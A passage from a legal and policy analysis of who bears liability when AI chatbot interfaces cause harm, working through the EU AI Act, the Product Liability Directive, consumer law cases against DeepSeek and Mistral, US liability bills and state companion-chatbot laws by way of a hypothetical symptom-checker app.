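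This rule mostly avoids the need to decide which layer failed, because the system's provider is responsible for the model and interface together, whether the problem started in the weights or in a button labelled "undress". Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for foreseeable overreliance on medical advice, but it would be much harder to apply because users are meant to rely on such advice to some extent, while an image either shows someone undressed without their consent or does not.

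### What model developers must tell builders

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that want to build on it documentation that helps them understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its input and output formats, the technical means needed for integration, and information about the training data. Developers of open-source models are mostly exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

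That list does not include warnings, confidence displays or other interface advice, though the word "limitations" arguably covers some of it. If Company A's tests showed that people act on wrong medical answers far more often when the caveats are missing, a builder would need to know that to understand the model's limitations. Company A could reply that this is a fact about readers and screens, and that Article 53 concerns the model. A court might accept either argument. Company A has a stronger case if it never ran such a test, because Article 53 does not clearly require one.

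For an app that is not high-risk, the Act does not require a builder such as Company B to follow even good recommendations from the developer on how to display answers. The documentation could still matter in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's warnings do in Utah's case against Snap.

The duty is stronger for high-risk systems. The builder and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply fully. The Omnibus added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. Because the builder must meet Article 14's oversight requirements, it could ask for anything the developer knows about how people misread the model's answers. But a large developer might offer every customer the same standard agreement, which a small builder would have little power to change.

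Article 50 does not apply to model developers as such. The European Commission only encourages them to add features that help builders identify AI interactions and mark generated content.

### The symptom app as general health information

Suppose Company B markets the app as general health information, and its features do not make it a medical device. The app is then not high-risk. Company B must mark the generated text and tell patients that they are dealing with AI, probably with reminders because the subject is health. Clinic C must support its staff's understanding of AI. Company A must give Company B its model documentation.

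None of these duties prevents what happened to the patient. Company B can remove the caveats, add the tick and still comply with Article 50, as long as it clearly labels the answer as coming from an AI system. The ban on manipulation applies only if the tick was purposefully deceptive and the other conditions are met. The European Commission points out that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful in other respects, and that misleading claims about a product can breach consumer law. Consumer law looks like the more promising route to accountability for the green tick.

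### The symptom app as a high-risk triage system

Now suppose Company B markets the same software to hospitals for deciding how urgently emergency patients need care. Clinic C uses it in its emergency department, with a nurse supervising. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 unless the software was already on the market and its design has not changed significantly.

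Company B would have to assess the risk that patients or nurses will trust a wrong answer, and reduce that risk through design where it can. Removing the caveats would be hard to justify in that assessment. Articles 13 and 14 also require that the nurse be able to interpret the output correctly, and a tick that isn't based on any measurement makes this harder. Company B would have to state the app's accuracy in its instructions and check that the whole system met the requirements before selling it.

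Clinic C would have to assign supervision of the app to someone with the training, authority and time to overrule it. If the nurse approved every recommendation because the clinic had given her too many patients, the clinic could be in breach even though Company B had designed the screen. Company A would not become the provider of the triage system, but it would need a written agreement with Company B about the information and help it supplies.

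Company B might try to avoid these duties by claiming an exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk, for instance because the system only does preparatory work. It would have to document its assessment, show it to authorities on request, and register the system. A tool that ranks emergency patients would have trouble qualifying.

The model, the interface and the mistake could be identical in both versions. The Act regulates the second version much more strictly because of how Company B intends people to use it. This is a reasonable way to focus on dangerous uses, but people with serious symptoms also ask general health apps what to do.

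### Fines and enforcement

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines. A company that breaks the bans in Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of Article 50 and most high-risk duties, and for providers of general-purpose models. Giving the authorities misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1 percent.

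For most large companies the higher figure is the limit, and for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower:

large company's maximum under Article 50 = the greater of €15 million and 3% of turnover

small company's maximum under Article 50 = the lesser of €15 million and 3% of turnover

A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million for a missing chatbot notice. If Company B had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine would be €120,000. The lower limit keeps one mistake from destroying a start-up. But application builders owe most of the duties that concern interfaces, and many of them are small, so the companies that design the screens often face the lowest maximum fines.

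National authorities enforce most of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. These would normally include ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, such as My AI in Snapchat. A national authority would usually deal with Company B, because Company A is a separate business. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain.

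Under new EU rules, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, require access to its systems and order it to keep records. These powers may not help injured people much, because the Office can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and the fines it imposes go into the EU budget.

Authorities have been able to enforce Article 50 only since August 2026. The AI Office can take up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request, and it must send the company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company broke the law. An Article 50 case that began on the first possible day could therefore still be at an early stage in December. When the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

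## The EU Product Liability Directive and American liability bills

Fines under the EU AI Act do not pay an injured patient's medical bills. For compensation, the patient could turn to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. (The original wording implied a start one day later, until the EU corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).)

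Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a chatbot launched in 2023 could still come under the new rules. Replacing the underlying model might qualify as a substantial modification, and redesigning a warning would qualify less clearly. Unless other safety rules set the threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also affects the hazard.

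A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to pass by 9 December. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

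Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive. The patient might also be able to sue the state for being late.

### Software and the information it produces

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Florida court had to work out whether Character.AI was a product, but the directive settles that question for the EU. The directive also covers free apps that a company supplies in the course of business, but not open-source software that people develop and share outside any business.

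Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper whose health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A company whose chatbot gave the same advice would probably cite that case. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice, whereas the software itself produces a chatbot's answers. The directive's introductory text supports the patient, since it states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Until a court decides, a claim about the symptom app's green tick or deleted caveats is safer than one about an answer's wording, because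 the tick and the deletion are plainly part of Company B's software design.

### When an interface makes a product defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. Judges ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular patient expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after its release.

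Most of this list could apply to an interface. The green tick is presentation, and it's easy to foresee that a patient will trust it. Foreseeable use also includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse caused by lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. Many cases of overreliance would fit that description.

A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so adding a line about AI making mistakes would not protect Company B. It would have a better defence if the app were merely imperfect, because people don't expect a chatbot to be right every time, and a product is not defective just because a better one exists. Restoring the caveats next month would not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Many American courts require the injured person to propose an alternative design. The directive does not, though having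 one would help the patient's case.

### Which losses count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The psychological harm must affect a person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Someone who developed diagnosed depression through a companion chatbot could claim, but a higher score on a loneliness questionnaire would not be enough. National law determines whether victims also receive money for pain and suffering.

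The directive covers damage to property unless the owner used it only for work, and it covers the loss of data that was not used for work. If a coding agent deleted a programmer's family photos, the programmer could claim the cost of recovering them, but not the cost of recovering a client's files. The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, such as Jake Moffatt's overpriced plane tickets.

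### Evidence and presumptions

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Since Company B probably holds most of the records, a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Company B may even have to compile its records into a new document, such as a table showing which version of the app each patient saw. This is a large change for some countries. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged going beyond its existing rules.

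A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

In the second situation, the patient's claim for compensation depends on whether the AI Act treats the app as a general or high-risk system. If Company B sold the app for emergency triage after December 2027 and ignored the rules on human oversight, the patient could prove that breach, and Company B would then have to show that the app was safe. Few safety rules apply to the version sold as general health information. Leaving out the AI notice would help the patient's case only if the notice is meant to prevent this kind of injury.

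Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. This could help the patient when experiments on an interface don't show that it probably caused one person's injury. An untreated illness is a typical result of an app that hides advice to see a doctor. But Company B can rebut the presumption. If its own trial showed that the hidden caveats accounted for only a tenth of delayed visits, a judge would have to decide whether that was enough to rebut it.

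A further presumption applies where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. This should help most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, and may change little in Ireland, where judges already ask what is more likely than not.

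### Who pays the patient's €100,000

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is anyone who puts their own name on it. The manufacturer of a component is also liable if a defect in that component made the whole product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

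In the symptom app, Company B is the manufacturer and Company A's model is a component. Suppose the patient's losses come to €100,000.

| Where the defect was | Most the patient can claim from Company A | Most the patient can claim from Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Only in Company B's interface | €0 | €100,000 |
| Only in Company A's model | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| In both | €100,000 | €100,000 |

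The patient can collect €100,000 only once. Company B is liable in every row because a manufacturer answers for the components it builds in.

If the interface alone was unsafe, Company A's model, which supplied the caveats that Company B deleted, was not a defective component. Even if a court found some fault in the model, Company A would escape liability by proving that Company B's design made the app defective. This defence is clearer than any Google had in the Character.AI case, where the extent of Google's participation was open to argument under the component theory.

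The answer is less obvious if the text that the caveats qualified was itself wrong. The patient could argue that the model was always defective and that the caveats only hid the fault. Company A would reply that the caveats were part of the component, and that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to diagnose illness reliably without them. A court might find against Company A if its instructions to customers had described the caveats as optional.

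When both companies are liable, each owes the patient the full amount, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other under national law. If the patient collects €100,000 from Company A and a court later assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to Company B, Company A can claim €70,000 from Company B. If Company B is bankrupt, Company A loses that money. Under the Florida rule behind the percentage verdict against Tesla, the patient would bear that loss instead.

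The companies can usually agree between themselves who pays, but neither can limit its liability to the patient by contract. A small software supplier can also have its customer waive the right to recover money from it. This helps a small firm that sells to a large manufacturer, but Company B is a small firm that buys from a large developer.

A court may reduce or refuse the award if the patient was also at fault. If the patient had ignored a doctor's instruction to go to hospital and a judge put that fault at 20 percent, the award might fall to €80,000. A patient who trusted an answer without being able to see its caveats would be much less at fault. A third person's mistake does not reduce the award, so Company B would still owe the full amount if a nurse had also told the patient not to worry.

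Company B might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts would judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what Company B knew, so declining to test its interface wouldn't help the company's defence. Some countries, including Finland, don't allow this defence.

### Why Clinic C may not have to pay

Clinic C neither made the app nor supplied a part of it, and the directive does not cover services as such. In 2011 the Court of Justice considered the case of a 13-year-old burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery in France. It held that the old directive did not cover a hospital that used someone else's defective product while treating a patient, although national law could still make the hospital liable, even without fault. The same reasoning probably applies to a clinic that uses the app as part of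 its care.

If Clinic C instead passes the app on to patients to use at home, it might be a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the patient can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

The clinic would lose this protection if it substantially modified the app or put its own name on it in a way that presented the clinic as the manufacturer. If the clinic had to alter the software to switch off a warning, for example, it might become liable as a manufacturer. If Company B had provided a setting for switching off the warning, Company B arguably consented to the change and would remain liable for it. Unless the clinic counts as a manufacturer, a patient who blames it for choosing a bad app or overloading its nurses has to sue under national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

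### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have let people seek evidence about a high-risk AI system from its provider or the organisation using it, in some cases before suing. It would also have made causation easier to prove by having courts presume that the defendant's breach of a duty of care had influenced the AI system's output, if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the judge considered that link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the system's output, or its failure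 to produce one, led to the damage.

The withdrawn rules could have applied to Clinic C and covered losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination, where national law compensates them. But they would have offered limited help to victims of overreliance, because the proposal's introductory text excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice. A nurse who followed a bad recommendation would seem to fit that exclusion, and Company B could have argued that the patient did too.

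### The AI LEAD Act

The US has no national product liability law comparable to the EU's. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would create one for AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse if the current Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing it.

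The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for their own use or someone else's. A deployer is anyone who "uses or operates" one for either purpose. Company A and Company B would therefore each be a developer of its own system, and Clinic C would be a deployer.

A claimant could hold a developer liable for careless design, for careless instructions or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for supplying it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last two claims do not require proof of carelessness. To prove careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The bill does not clearly extend this requirement to the strict liability claim for a defective product, so courts would have to decide whether a claimant could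 avoid it by bringing that claim instead.

The definition of "design" covers a product's intended or known characteristics, which is broad enough to include a tick or a hidden warning. But its examples are about models, such as the choice of training data, fine-tuning and unexpected skills. The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so an American in Moffatt's position could claim for the airfare.

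Deployers would get much more protection. Clinic C would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the app or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the clinic from the case on request, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could hold the clinic liable instead.

This rule shifts the cost of a bankruptcy to those further down the supply chain. If Company B went bankrupt, Clinic C could have to pay for a design it had no part in, and its only recourse would be a claim against the bankrupt company. Company A would owe nothing extra, although it is probably richer and helped to build the product. The rule does give clinics a reason to ask whether a start-up is insured before buying its software.

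The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises due process and fairness concerns. Applying the law to past harm also weakens the deterrence argument, since a new penalty can't improve a design that a company released years ago.

### New Jersey's bill

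New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would place strict liability on a much wider group. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill would cover chatbot developers and businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available. An Assembly committee approved the bill five to one, with one abstention, on 19 October 2026. In mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee and still needed to pass both chambers and go to the governor.

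The bill follows a model that three advocacy groups wrote for state legislatures. The model, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), defines a chatbot provider as "any person creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot" and a chatbot as an automated system that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation".

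On these definitions, Clinic C would be a provider because it makes the app available, but Company A might not be. The model bill separately defines a "model" as the system underlying a chatbot, so a company that licensed only the model could argue that it had not created a chatbot. The AI LEAD Act would do nearly the opposite, normally letting the clinic out of the case and keeping the developers in.

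The model bill makes a provider liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Ordinary strict liability requires a defect, which is why a knife maker does not pay for every cut, but the bill does not mention one. Read literally, the clause would make Company B pay if its app gave sound advice to take up running and the user broke an ankle. Judges would probably look for a limit, either in the word "caused" or in a separate sentence that treats chatbots as products for product liability claims. Legislators could set the limit themselves by adding the word "defective".

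*Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reports that committee member Carol Murphy voted for the bill despite "certain reservations", and that the committee left questions open about its geographic scope. The bill also sets privacy rules, with a $5,000 civil penalty for each violation.

### Should companies pay even if they were careful?

Supporters of strict liability point out that users can't inspect a chatbot or negotiate over its design. Winters and colleagues compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Negligence law can also do that, but the victim has to prove which precaution the company should have taken, usually from records the company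 holds.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposes a similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026). It argues that a brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in predictable ways, whereas AI systems keep changing and the same output can help one person and harm another. This argument is fair for answers but much weaker for interfaces, because a warning behind a "Show more" button is in the same place for everyone, and the company can predict that many people will miss it. Constant change can also be a reason to hold the company liable, since it makes most of the changes.

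A better argument against strict liability concerns the people a product helps. Suppose a hypothetical health app earns its maker €150,000 a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, causes two injuries a year costing €100,000 each. Under negligence law, the company owes nothing and the two victims bear their own losses. Under strict liability without a defect requirement, it owes €200,000, loses €50,000 a year and probably closes. If the app also sends five people a year to hospital in time, sparing each of them a €100,000 injury, the company earns nothing extra for this, and closing the app leaves patients €300,000 a year worse off.

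A defect requirement removes much of this problem, since an app with every reasonable precaution would often be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. But it brings back some of the dispute about reasonable care that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The EU directive and a negligence claim might therefore produce the same result for many interfaces, and the directive's main advantage would be its rules on evidence.

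Another way to protect both groups is to pay victims from a fund. The US did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. It finances the fund with a tax on each dose. The EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes for injured people when no company can be made to pay, including when the liable company is insolvent, but it does not require them to set one up.

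## Consumer protection law and companion chatbot rules

Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat their customers. Unlike product liability law, which compensates people after a product has hurt them, it can be used by a regulator against a misleading screen before anyone is hurt. It applies to the business that offers the product to the public, even if another company trained the model.

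### How EU law defines a misleading practice

The main EU statute is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading actions, which include false statements and true ones whose overall presentation is likely to deceive. It also bans misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out information consumers need, hides it, or gives it unclearly or too late.

Either practice breaks the law only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying a product. A regulator does not have to find a customer who was misled.

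In the symptom app example, Company B's green tick could be a misleading action, and removing the caveats could be a misleading omission. Signing up for the app would count as a transactional decision, but the patient's decision to put off seeing a doctor probably wouldn't, since it isn't about Company B's product.

In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even the average consumer, whom EU law describes as "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Automation bias is presumably one of those biases. The ruling could therefore weaken a company's argument that the average consumer already knows chatbots make mistakes.

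A stricter test protects vulnerable groups. It applies when a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. A court then asks how the practice would affect an average member of that group. For a companion app aimed at 13-year-olds, the court would consider the effect on an average 13-year-old.

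### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case on 2 April 2025 against two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In the decision that closed the case, AGCM (2025) describes the alleged breach as giving users too little information about hallucinations, meaning inaccurate, misleading or invented answers. AGCM said in its opening notice that the chat window contained no warning about them, according to *Delibera 273 25 CONS*, a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM.

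DeepSeek replied that it did warn people. A line under the text box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and answers on sensitive topics carried a similar line. Both were in English, even for people writing in Italian. The wording was also odd, because people use encyclopaedias "for reference" and generally expect them to be right. DeepSeek also argued that no company had eliminated hallucinations, and that it met its duty of care by improving its training data and letting its models look things up.

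The company then offered to change the interface.

| Part of the product | Before | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Under the text box | "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English | A permanent notice in Italian that answers may be inaccurate and that users should always check them |
| Answers on medicine, law or finance | "This response is AI generated, for reference only", in English | A notice in Italian telling users to check the answer's accuracy |
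| Terms of use | English only | A full Italian translation, linked from the permanent notice |

DeepSeek also promised to put the warning on its sign-up page, above the button that creates an account, and to reduce hallucinations through better training and access to current information.

On 16 December 2025 the authority made these promises binding and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. The company had 90 days to carry them out. If it fails to comply, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated failures can suspend its business for up to 30 days.

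AGCM considered the new notices and translations enough to resolve the complaint, and treated the promise to improve the models as a welcome extra. The complaint was that people didn't know how unreliable the answers were, so DeepSeek could resolve it without making the answers more reliable.

The authority called the permanent notice effective because of its wording, language, visibility and link to the terms. It cited no evidence that users would read the notice or check more answers because of it. The new text is clearer, but an experiment could have shown whether it changed users' behavior.

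### Mistral, Nova AI and Use AI

The French company Mistral, which trains its own models, faced the same allegation over its chatbot Le Chat. According to the decision (AGCM, 2026), Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate. It also pointed to a help page on the subject and said that Le Chat's answers generally advised users to verify them when necessary. Mistral agreed to show a permanent notice in Italian saying that Le Chat can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. The app has less room, so its shorter notice mentions possible errors but leaves out the advice to check.

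This case also ended without a finding of infringement, so the authority never ruled on whether hallucinations are common knowledge. The argument that they are has some force against requiring a general notice but much less against a complaint about one kind of question, because someone may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing how often they get drug doses wrong.

Nova AI, an app that gives users access to several chatbots, is more relevant to companies that build on other people's models. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the company behind it agreed to warn users about hallucinations and to explain that the app only provides a single interface to those chatbots, without combining or processing their answers. The authority could therefore hold the company accountable for the app's interface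 without deciding which chatbot was at fault for a wrong answer.

In November 2026 the authority opened another such case, against Use AI, which sells a single subscription to models including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports that the authority is examining what Use AI tells customers about hallucinations, usage limits and the conversion of trials into paid subscriptions. The authority also suspects the company of obstructing customers' right to cancel within 14 days. The case is due to finish within 270 days.

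### The dispute over the Digital Services Act

Because the Italian cases concerned the internet, the competition authority had to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion. AGCOM declined to give one in the DeepSeek and Mistral cases, saying the matter fell under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which it enforces in Italy, because the chatbots worked like search engines.

AGCM disagreed and described a small test. When someone typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian, Google returned results about a Dalida song with that title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The authority added that DeepSeek searched the web only if users turned that function on, and that consumer law would apply even if the DSA did too.

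Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This wording seems to cover designs that cause overreliance. However, the article applies only to "online platforms", which store information from users and spread it to the public, so an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it. The article also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers.

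The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT under the DSA, as Help Consumatori's *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox, Commissione europea* reports. This does not settle whether Article 25 covers chatbots in general. The article applies to platforms, so designation as a search engine would not be enough to bring a chatbot's interface under it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. It would cover Company B whether or not its app counted as a platform.

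The proposal also includes a blacklist of ten designs that would always be illegal. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists them as they appear in a leaked draft. Most concern sales, such as hiding a price or making a subscription hard to cancel, but one bans notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user, which could apply to companion chatbots. None of the ten mentions a hidden safety warning or an unearned sign of reliability, so a regulator would have to challenge Company B's tick under the general ban.

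Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, which they describe as a clarification of existing law. This would help in cases about free chatbots, where the user never buys anything and the harm comes from using the chatbot for too long.

The proposal would also widen the test for vulnerability to include a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Someone frightened by a sudden symptom or recently bereaved might qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, even though it can make a companion chatbot hard to stop using.

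Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but it would mostly just require companies to let people switch such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves it to users to act. The Commission had considered requiring the features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal works for EDRi, a digital rights group that campaigns for stronger rules, but the objection is sound, because if few people change their defaults, an off switch mostly protects those who already know they have a problem.

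Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for widespread breaches. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law entered into force.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if:

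- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices.

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads no one, as long as it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Company B's deletion of the caveats fits this test fairly well. A delayed diagnosis is a substantial injury, patients couldn't avoid it because they never saw the advice, and a tidier screen is a small benefit. If Company B had displayed the caveats prominently, it could argue that patients could reasonably have avoided the harm.

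On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children, and tell users and parents about risks. The orders covered companies that offer chatbots to the public, including Snap, whose My AI runs on another company's technology.

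The inquiry is a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can use what it learns to open cases, but these studies can be slow. Its study of social media and video streaming services began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024.

The FTC had already referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department in January 2025, citing alleged risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair days later, objected that the complaint misapplied the law and conflicted with the First Amendment. The state cases against Snap and OpenAI rely on similar consumer laws, but state officials can bring them without waiting for federal action.

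The FTC can sometimes act against a supplier that never deals with consumers, on the theory that the supplier gave others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. It used this theory in 2024 against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. It set aside the resulting order in December 2025, so a similar case against a model developer looks unlikely for now.

### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

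California and New York have gone further by requiring certain interface features by law. New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and always for known minors | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day |
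| Reminders in long conversations | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | For everyone, at least every three hours: this is not a human |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The state attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 per day |

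SB 243 also requires operators to publish their suicide protocols and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from minors. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, though that number alone will not show whether anyone called a helpline.

Both laws place these duties on the "operator". In California, this is whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A developer that only licenses its model to another company normally wouldn't be an operator, even if the model generated every harmful message. If My AI counts as a companion chatbot, Snap is its operator and OpenAI probably isn't. OpenAI's position is different with ChatGPT because it offers ChatGPT to the public itself.

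New York's definition covers anyone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user. A state lawyer might argue that a developer running the model on its own servers operates the companion for users, but the wording fits the company behind the app much better.

The definitions of a companion also differ. California's law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, except those used only for purposes such as customer service. This definition could include a general assistant like ChatGPT. New York's law covers only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained relationship and that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might escape New York's law by removing the unprompted questions, although a user could become just as attached without them. The symptom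 app probably falls outside both laws.

Washington State passed its own law, HB 2225, in 2026. From January 2027, it will require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. It also bans manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection act. Banning a technique seems more promising than adding reminders, because it requires the company to change its product instead of relying on the child to resist the technique.

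### Do warnings and reminders work?

In a 2025 experiment with 400 people, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer about mistakes and two other ways of discouraging overreliance on a language model. All three reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people rely on the model more appropriately, because they also led people to reject good advice. Like the Article 50 notice, DeepSeek's permanent notice is the same for right and wrong answers. The extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers is better targeted, but a patient still can't use it to identify which medical answer is wrong.

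Many users also cannot follow the instruction to "always check." People often ask a chatbot about a symptom because they don't know the answer. If they should call a doctor, the notice should say so.

Telling people that a chatbot is not human works only if they believed it was. Many people who are attached to a companion know that it is software. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Character.AI already displayed a notice above its chats that everything characters say is made up. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the communication researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that mandatory reminders could do harm. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and reminding a lonely person of this could deepen their distress. This harm is plausible, but it would take a trial of the reminders to show how common it is.

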